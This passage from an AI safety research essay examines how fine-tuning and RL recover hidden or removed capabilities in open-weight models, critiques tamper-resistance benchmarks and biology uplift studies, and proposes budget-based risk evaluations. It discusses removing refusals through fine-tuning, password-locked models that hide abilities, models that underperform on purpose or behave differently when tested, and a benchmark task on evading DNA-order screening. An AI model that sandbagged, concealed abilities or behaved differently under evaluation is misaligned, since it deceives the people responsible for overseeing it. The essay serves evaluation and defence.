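A second account does cover RL. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, treat training as a trade-off between earning more reward and staying close to the original model. In the idealised case, the best compromise gives each behaviour *y* the probability

*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

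Here *p*₀ is the behaviour's probability before training, *R* is its reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use an equation of the same form for systems that minimise free energy, with low energy in place of high reward. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same equation if the demonstrations determine which behaviours have low energy.

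Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, and one that succeeded once in a million would reach only about 2%. If the original probability were exactly zero, it would stay zero.

Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce in practice on a limited budget. They call this its accessible support, and they distinguish four cases:

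- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more reliable.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if someone samples enough attempts, and training can make it common.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, because reaching it takes a series of unlikely intermediate steps.
- The model has no route to the behaviour without new information, new tools or a different way of learning.

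In the first two cases, training elicits an ability the model already has. In the others, it has to create one by expanding what the model can reach. Li and Liu say that long reasoning and tool use over many steps can involve a barrier. Reward alone doesn't help much with such tasks, because ordinary sampling rarely gets far enough to earn any. Searches that keep promising partial attempts, rewards for intermediate steps, and demonstrations from a stronger model can all help. Creating abilities is therefore not unique to RL, which can also merely elicit them, since imitating demonstrations can create them too.

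Their paper argues for a distinction but reports no experiments and offers no standard way to measure accessible support. Where to draw this distinction also depends on how many attempts someone can make, since a person who makes a million may find behaviours that someone limited to a hundred would never see.

The account works less well for abilities that a model has but never shows. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models so that they produced random text unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a useful answer is outside such a model's accessible support, so the account would classify training that restored it as creating an ability, even though the same weights produce the answer when the password is present. EDL fits this case better because it measures how much the training has to add, whatever the model did beforehand.

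### Does RL create abilities or amplify them?

Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that it doesn't, because the base model (the model before RL) already contains all the reasoning paths that the trained model uses. The main evidence is a comparison of pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, before and after RL. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the trained model does better with one attempt, but the base model often matches or beats it when both get many attempts.

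*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next word, but got right after RL. When the researchers sampled 64 varied answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. It solved them in 23.5% of single samples, so the problems were never far beyond its ability. Much longer training also raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers interpret as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

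The strongest counterevidence comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in a family called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. After RL in stages, it solved all of them. Failing 128 times on one puzzle is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, but failing that often on every puzzle in the family makes a rate that high unlikely. Only complete solutions counted, though, so the model may have been able to solve parts of the puzzles before RL.

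Both results could be right for different starting points. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, concludes that RL sharpens existing behaviour when the model sometimes succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated. It also cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work. If they do, some of the error repair that long tasks require may also be latent in them.

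Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems with a single final answer. On long tasks, the two sides may partly be describing the same change, one at the level of single steps and the other at the level of the whole task. Suppose RL raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% on each of 100 independent steps. At every step, training only amplifies something the model usually did already. But the model's chance of finishing the whole task rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. An evaluator who gave the original model 128 attempts would almost certainly see no successes and might conclude that RL created the ability.

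### Why long tasks stay flat and then improve

The same arithmetic gives the length of task that a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that every step has the same chance *p* of success, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects an error. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

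With the required success rate *s* set to one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% it can complete 138, and at 99.9% it can complete 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete.

| Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4 | 1 in 37 million |
| 8% | 8 | 0.02% |
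| 4% | 17 | 2% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |

An evaluator who made 30 attempts at the 100-step task would probably see no successes in any of the first three rows, but would almost certainly see at least one in the fourth. Results that showed no improvement can therefore start to rise after one more halving.

Length also starves RL of successes to reward. A model that gets about 91% of steps right finishes a 100-step task roughly once in 10,000 attempts. If someone trains it with 1,000 attempts, the chance that even one earns a reward is

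1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

They would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, nearly as many as the small software-repair model made before reaching its best score.

If the trainer can check the work after every ten steps and give partial credit, RL can reward some progress from the beginning, because the same model reaches the first checkpoint in about 40% of attempts.

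A model can learn missing facts without making any successful attempts of its own, because it can learn directly from text that contains them. It can also learn long tasks directly from demonstrations, but these have to cover many more situations, including the mistakes the model will make and how to recover from them.

### How well the arithmetic fits real models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make more mistakes as a task gets longer, even when they have all the knowledge they need. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and told them at every turn which word to look up. The model only had to add that word's number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside facts. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy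 within 15 turns.

This is direct evidence that reliability over many steps is separate from knowledge. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models performed better with a long record, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate.

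Models trained with RL to reason before answering, by contrast, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. RL may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the record. Or they may have been less exposed to past errors because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the record. If RL is the reason, training can make a model more reliable over many steps without teaching it new facts.

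Repairing errors also lets a model complete longer tasks, because only unrepaired errors make a task fail. If a model with a 4% error rate per step fixes three quarters of its errors instead of half, the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 34 steps to 69. Making half as many errors would give the same gain.

Evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted METR's early results fairly well. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. He later changed his mind, arguing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

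But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks are easy. It finishes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The agent seems much less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, although its failure rate is constant within each kind of task.

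*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point and uses repeated runs to address the problem. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a task as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest that it rises, or that longer tasks are harder per minute of human work. The newer data are less clear because the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao worked alone, AI assistants did much of the derivation, and the conclusions rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

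These complications affect how suddenly a flat score might start to rise. If errors cause more errors, preventing the early ones helps more than the formula predicts, and the rise could be sharper. If tasks vary a lot in difficulty, the average score will rise more gradually, because the model will learn to complete some groups of tasks before others. The formula is therefore a good reason not to read a flat score as a lack of progress, but a poor basis for predicting when the score will rise.

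### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would hide knowledge and long-task skill equally well in one model, then restore both on equal budgets. It would build on *The Elicitation Game*, in which Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password and compared techniques for bringing them out. The new experiment would add a long task and a matched test of knowledge.

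Researchers could use bookkeeping as a harmless subject, starting with a model that reliably answers questions about tax rules and closes a firm's accounts over 100 steps. They would lock both abilities behind a password, using the same method, so that they could still measure what the model can do by entering the password. Without the password, accuracy on single questions and single steps should fall to the same level, for example from 99% to 90%. If researchers matched success on whole tasks instead, small errors remaining after fine-tuning could make a nearly restored skill look as if it hadn't returned.

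Researchers would then fine-tune one copy of the model to restore the tax knowledge and another to restore the accounting skill, using the same amount of training text and computing for each. Separate copies would keep the accounting demonstrations from also teaching the tax rules. The long tasks should include every rule the model needs, as Sinha and colleagues' task did, so that missing facts couldn't cause a failure. The researchers would also need two comparison models, one without the knowledge and one without the skill. The first would have been trained on data that left out the tax rules, and the second could be a version saved before its developer trained it to act over many steps.

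If recovery speed depends mainly on whether the weights already hold an ability, both locked abilities should return quickly, and both comparison models should need much more training. If skills are inherently slower to restore than knowledge, the locked accounting ability should return more slowly than the other locked ability, even on single steps.

If task length is the obstacle, accuracy on single steps should return as fast as the facts do, but success on whole tasks should lag behind. If fine-tuning brought both the tax answers and the accounting steps back to 98%, the knowledge would look almost fully restored. But by the simple formula, the model would finish the accounts only 13% of the time, compared with 37% before the lock, even though the accounting steps had recovered as fully as the tax answers.

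## Whether knowledge-recovery tests misjudge the risk

Nobody has yet compared restoring facts with restoring long-horizon skills in the same model, but developers still have to decide what to release. The available tests mostly measure whether a tampered model agrees to harmful requests or answers hazardous questions. These tests can underestimate or overestimate the risk, and they can lead developers to attribute abilities to fine-tuning that the model already had.

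### What two tampering tests record

The broadest test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures models' willingness to answer harmful requests. It subjected 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and reported the highest score among versions that had lost no more than 10% of their original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

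The limit on lost accuracy matters because, without it, the settings that produced the most harmful-looking answers cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. That version would comply with almost any request, but its answers probably weren't much help.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. These scores are strong evidence that attackers can undo refusal training in open-weight models, but weak evidence of what the tampered models can do, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. MMLU-Pro contains no long tasks, so it doesn't test whether the models can complete them. Fine-tuning can also damage an agent skill while leaving the model strong at other things, as happened with the theorem prover that lost its ability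 to call tools.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure knowledge instead. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps to recover hazardous knowledge and pause every 100 steps to ask it 100 of WMDP's biology questions and 100 questions from each of three general tests. They combine the results into one number:

resistance = average over the attack of (1 − *B*(*t*)) × *G*(*t*)

Here *B*(*t*) is accuracy on the hazardous questions after *t* steps, and *G*(*t*) is average accuracy on the general tests. (The published formula is an integral, but the reported scores are all below 1, so they must be averages.) Multiplying the two terms penalises a model that becomes safe only by losing general ability. Averaging over the whole attack rewards delay, so a model that regains the hazardous knowledge after 400 steps scores better than one that regains it after 50.

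The score doesn't compare a model with its own starting point, which is a serious weakness. Suppose two models answer 60% of the general questions correctly throughout the attack. One answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly and scores 0.36, while the other answers 60% and scores 0.24. Neither has resisted the attack, and the first scores higher only because it knew less biology. Eight of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested had no added defence against tampering, including Phi-3-Mini, which had the highest score, 0.358.

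A broken model can also look safe. In the comparison of twelve unlearning methods, the model in last place, trained with a defence called TAR, got 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong on average. Random guessing gets only 75% wrong, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Hossain and colleagues also tested a TAR model and found that part of its poor general score came from not following the requested answer format.

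Small differences in the ranking mean little because, with 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For example, a version of Llama 3 with a different defence scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 used as its baseline scored 0.316.

### Attacks that stop too early

A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B with a weakened attack, which used few steps and mostly harmless data. Tuning the defence lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82.

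*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 4,000 examples make only 500 steps at eight examples per step. The comparison still favours outside testing, because developers have little reason to search for attacks that break their own defences.

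The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor measure of the resources an attack requires, as the Evo 2 results showed. Casper and colleagues list tokens, computing power and effort as other possible measures, but researchers haven't settled on one.

TamperBench's nine attacks do not include RL, and neither do TamperTest's. This omission matters little for recovering facts but more for long tasks, as the gains from RL on software repair show. Using only RL would also be a mistake, since it failed to unlock some password-locked models. Because success on a long task can rise suddenly after a series of flat results, a flat result is informative only about budgets up to the largest one tested.

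### Two models whose order reverses

An invented example shows how a knowledge test can rank two models the wrong way round. Imagine a hazardous project of 50 steps, ten of which each need a different hazardous fact. A model knows each fact with probability *k* and carries out each step correctly, after any repairs, with probability *s*. If all of these are independent, then

P(finishing the project) = *k*¹⁰ × *s*⁵⁰

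Suppose one developer filtered hazardous facts out of model A's pretraining data, while another used unlearning on model B, which left the facts latent. A is a reliable agent, and B is less reliable. One attacker has $1,000, enough to make B relearn the facts but not to collect the documents missing from A's data. Another has $100,000, enough to collect those documents and do some training on long tasks.

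| | Model A, $1,000 | Model B, $1,000 | Model A, $100,000 | Model B, $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known (*k*) | 30% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Steps done correctly (*s*) | 99% | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Chance of finishing | About 1 in 280,000 | 5% | 36% | 8% |

With $1,000, B is the more dangerous model, and a knowledge-recovery test would correctly show this. With $100,000, A is more than four times as likely as B to finish the project. A knowledge test with a larger budget wouldn't reveal this difference, because both models would then have recovered 95% of the facts and would look equally dangerous. The evaluator has to vary the budget and test the models on the whole project.

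The order could reverse even for the attacker with $1,000. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used abstracts supplied in their prompts. If A could similarly look up the missing facts with a search tool, its chance of finishing would be 36% without any fine-tuning. Filtering would then have made A look safe when tested without the search tool, while doing little to limit what it could do with one.

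### Good answers and failed experiments

Knowledge tests can also overstate the risk, because a person who gets good answers may still be unable to act on them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

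Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests and answers. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

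The trial had nine successes, too few to show whether AI raises or lowers the success rate. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

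The results for partial progress were somewhat different. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

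By contrast, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices with AI answered written biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. That study also used models from around mid-2025. An evaluator who assumed the same fourfold gain in the laboratory would probably have overestimated the risk from that generation of models.

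The novices lacked some of the right information as well as the manual skill. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones about as often as those without it. Better models, or models fine-tuned in biology, might have helped more at this stage.

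The trial by Hong and colleagues used ordinary models that are now more than a year old, and it measured how much a model helps a beginner. It can't show what a fine-tuned model would add, how much an experienced biologist would gain, or what an agent could do by itself in a computer intrusion, which requires no laboratory skill.

### When refusal removal passes for new capability

Fine-tuning can raise a harmfulness score just by making a model refuse less, and simple arithmetic can separate this effect from a gain in ability. If *w* is the share of questions a model answers and *a* is its accuracy on those it answers, its score is *w* × *a*. The change after fine-tuning then splits into two parts:

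change in score = (*w*₁ − *w*₀) × *a*₀ + *w*₁ × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Suppose a model answers 5% of hazardous questions before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards, while its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 62%. Its score, the share of all questions it answers correctly, rises from 3% to about 59%. Greater willingness to answer accounts for 54 points of that rise, and greater ability for about 2.

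But *a*₀ is hard to measure in a model that refuses nearly everything, since the few questions it answers may be the easy ones. The cleaner method is to remove refusals first and use the resulting model as the baseline for further training. OpenAI did something close to this with gpt-oss.

TamperBench's score is vulnerable to this confusion because it combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than the versions without that training. Hossain and colleagues found similar refusal rates in both groups and attribute the higher scores to better answers. So one model can score higher than another because it is more useful in general, even though tampering weakened both models' safeguards about equally.

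The split also helps a developer forecast what more training would do. A hundred times more of the same training will add little if refusal removal explains the whole gain, but more training could make the model much more capable if it is learning to do something new.

### Agent-based tests in biology

A test can get closer to action without putting novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models software tools and three biology tasks. The models had to design DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, design orders that DNA sellers' screening would miss, and write a program to make a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

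Software checks the finished work, so the agent gets no credit for describing a method that it fails to carry out. For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired qualified biologists who could program and gave them up to five hours per job. The biologists' average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. The models did best on fragment design and the robot program, where published methods exist, and several got perfect scores. They did worst on the screening job, which has no published method.

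Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on every job, but that can't be quite right for the screening job, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at it. The scores are corrected for refusals, but no correction can estimate the ability of a model that never attempts the job. Testing versions without refusals would supply the missing results, and would also be more realistic for an open-weight model.

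The researchers also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot to assemble harmless DNA from a commercial kit, and all three assemblies worked. When a program failed to run, a person passed the error message back to the model, which usually fixed the problem immediately.

The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the job. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its own work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory someone kept showing it the errors. A multiple-choice test could not have revealed this difference. The difference suggests that some of an agent's failures on longer tasks may disappear when a person checks its work, so evaluators should report how much human help the agent gets.

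These jobs are still short. Liu and colleagues describe them as steps along one possible route to a hazardous sequence and acknowledge leaving out other steps. Each job also starts afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next. High scores on all three would therefore not show that an agent could complete the route, though they would be better evidence of it than correct answers about the same subjects.

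### The case for keeping knowledge tests

One advantage of knowledge tests is their lower cost. TamperBench required roughly 7,560 tampering runs to test 21 models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each pairing. The same number of RL runs on software repair would cost $20 million to $38 million, at the $2,600 to $5,000 per run estimated earlier. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to test every attack even with ordinary fine-tuning.

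Knowledge-recovery tests are also easy to repeat. Two teams that put the same questions to the same model should get nearly the same score, whereas results on a long task depend on the agent's software, the number of attempts, the token limit and the quality of the checks. A long task takes experts months to build and may soon become too easy as models improve. For more than two years, researchers have used WMDP's questions to compare unlearning methods.

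In some cases, a lack of knowledge may be an attacker's main obstacle. Zhang imagines five criminals who are good with AI tools and have moderate funds but know little about their target. A test of whether a model supplies the missing facts suits this group well, although Zhang would also test the model over several sessions. Another example is a lone microbiology graduate with access to a university laboratory. That person already has much of the knowledge, so the better test is whether a model helps with planning and solving problems.

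Knowledge tests are therefore worth keeping as a screen. If a model still lacks the facts after serious attempts to restore them, and can't look them up with a search tool, a project that depends on those facts is unlikely to succeed. If it regains the facts, the evaluator needs a harder test, because knowing the facts doesn't show that the model can complete the project.

ABC-Bench also suggests that better tests need not be prohibitively expensive. Its scoring is automatic, and the 34 expert attempts used for comparison cost about $6,800 in fees, at $200 each. Writing the tasks must have cost more, but other evaluators can reuse them.

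### Attackers in developers' frameworks

How much fine-tuning a test should include depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. Many developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Zhang collected every description of a potential attacker from the frameworks of the 12 developers that had one as of 21 April 2026.

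The frameworks' descriptions of attackers vary widely. Magic, an AI coding company, gives the most specific one in its threshold for cyberattacks, which concerns a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three frameworks (Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's) describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

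Only G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, mentions fine-tuning by name in the passages Zhang quotes. The passages from Microsoft and OpenAI imply it. Under Microsoft's framework, testers should extrapolate to the resources available to attackers. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could draw out of a model, given the access they would have. For a model with public weights, that access includes fine-tuning. But a developer could follow any of these principles and still choose a fine-tuning budget too small to raise scores on long tasks.

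Developers fall short of even these loose commitments. Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, and as of March 2026 they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported removing refusals from Inkling. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax mostly have not published descriptions of attackers.

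The law has done little to fill the gap so far. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. For weapons and cyberattacks, governments have mostly required developers to disclose what they do rather than run particular tests. Disclosure rules make it easier to see that a developer skipped a fine-tuning test, but they don't by themselves make the developer run one.

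### A fuller report

A more useful report would replace the single score with several curves, each showing how well a model does on tasks of one length as the fine-tuning budget grows. For example, an evaluator could test the model on single questions, tasks that take an expert an hour, and tasks that take several days, at budgets from $100 to $1 million. The budget should include data and staff as well as computing power.

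The baseline should be the released model with its refusals removed and a search tool attached. The evaluator would then train one copy of it on demonstrations, another with RL, and a third on demonstrations followed by RL. The copies are kept separate because each method can fail where another works.

The demonstrations are also a partial check against a model that underperforms on purpose, as they were in the auditing experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. Bengio and colleagues warn that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

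Evaluators should also label every curve with the type of attacker it represents. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, group size and structure, equipment, money and time. The proposal comes from a master's project, and nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would apply the categories in the same way. But its bands for money and time are concrete enough to use. The table combines some of these bands with the training costs estimated in earlier sections.

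| Attacker | Money and time | What the evaluator should try |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can use a model but not train one | Under $1,000 and up to a week | A version with refusals removed, plus a search tool |
| A small group that includes someone who can train models | Up to $50,000 and up to six months | Relearning, existing demonstrations, and RL on existing environments |
| A well-funded organisation with specialists | $1 million to $10 million and more than six months | New demonstrations, purpose-built environments, and large RL runs |

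The evaluator should consider that the attacker in the top row may start with a model whose safeguards someone else has already disabled. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone with no technical skill can download one of these.

The middle row deserves the most attention. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. That is about ten times the cost of the software-repair training described earlier. A group with that budget would probably lack practice tasks for its own project and people able to tell good work from bad. An evaluator could estimate how much this matters by giving one training team expert help with the tasks and another team none.

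For each point on a curve, the report should give the number of attempts, the success rate on one attempt and on several, and the average number of steps completed. The average step count matters most when no attempt succeeds, as on OpenAI's cyber ranges.

Evaluators can reduce costs by testing the ends of each curve first. If the largest budget brings no improvement on a long task, and the training worked on easier tasks, there is little reason to test smaller budgets. If the largest budget does help, a few runs at intermediate budgets will show roughly where improvement begins. Evaluators could also use harmless tasks of similar structure for most of the long tasks, and keep a small set of hazardous ones private to check that the results carry over.

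A fuller report would still leave it uncertain how much a model would help someone cause harm. The laboratory trial found little sign that models that did well on biology tests greatly helped novices, so developers would sometimes need trials with people as well. These trials are too slow and expensive to run for every fine-tuned version, and they make most sense when an agent-based test has already shown a large improvement.

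### What the results would mean for access

The same curve can support different decisions about whether a developer should offer supervised fine-tuning as a service, offer RL as a service or publish the weights. The table assumes that the test used a hazardous task or a close substitute.

| Result | Supervised fine-tuning service | RL service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals is enough for long tasks | Test each customer's model for lost refusals before it goes into service | Apply the same check | Anyone can have the ability cheaply, so release is hard to justify |
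| Facts return, but long tasks stay flat at every budget | Screen the data, and apply unlearning again after training | Little extra concern within the tested budget | Assume that attackers have the facts, and ask which of them lack only those |
| Demonstrations improve long tasks | Screen for recorded sessions of hazardous work, and limit large jobs | Check any demonstrations used before RL | Expect more risk whenever a stronger model can produce better demonstrations |
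| Only RL improves long tasks | Keep it open with ordinary screening | Review customers' environments and reward checks, and limit the budget | Protection lasts only while attackers lack the money, tasks or expertise for RL |
| Nothing improves facts or long tasks | Keep it open, and retest when methods change | Keep it open up to the tested budget | Release is easier to defend, but only with a wide margin for better methods |

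The developer of a hosted service needs to test only up to the largest fine-tuning job it will sell, including jobs that a customer might split across several accounts. It can lower that limit if new evidence appears, and it can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. A flat curve up to the limit is therefore useful, even if it would rise at ten times the budget.

Someone who publishes weights has no such limit. The relevant budget is whatever the most capable plausible attacker could spend over the years the model remains worth using, with training methods and demonstrations that don't exist yet. Suppose performance on long tasks stays flat up to $100,000 of fine-tuning and starts to rise at $1 million. If better methods halve the cost every year, the $1 million result will cost about $125,000 after three years, and a developer who tested only up to $100,000 would have seen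 no sign of the improvement.

Better open-weight models will also appear in that time, and an attacker may prefer one of those. So the developer should ask how much the release adds to what attackers could already do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but compare the new model with existing ones after fine-tuning each on the same budget. Otherwise a new model that responds unusually well to fine-tuning could look no more dangerous than existing ones because nobody had fine-tuned any of them.
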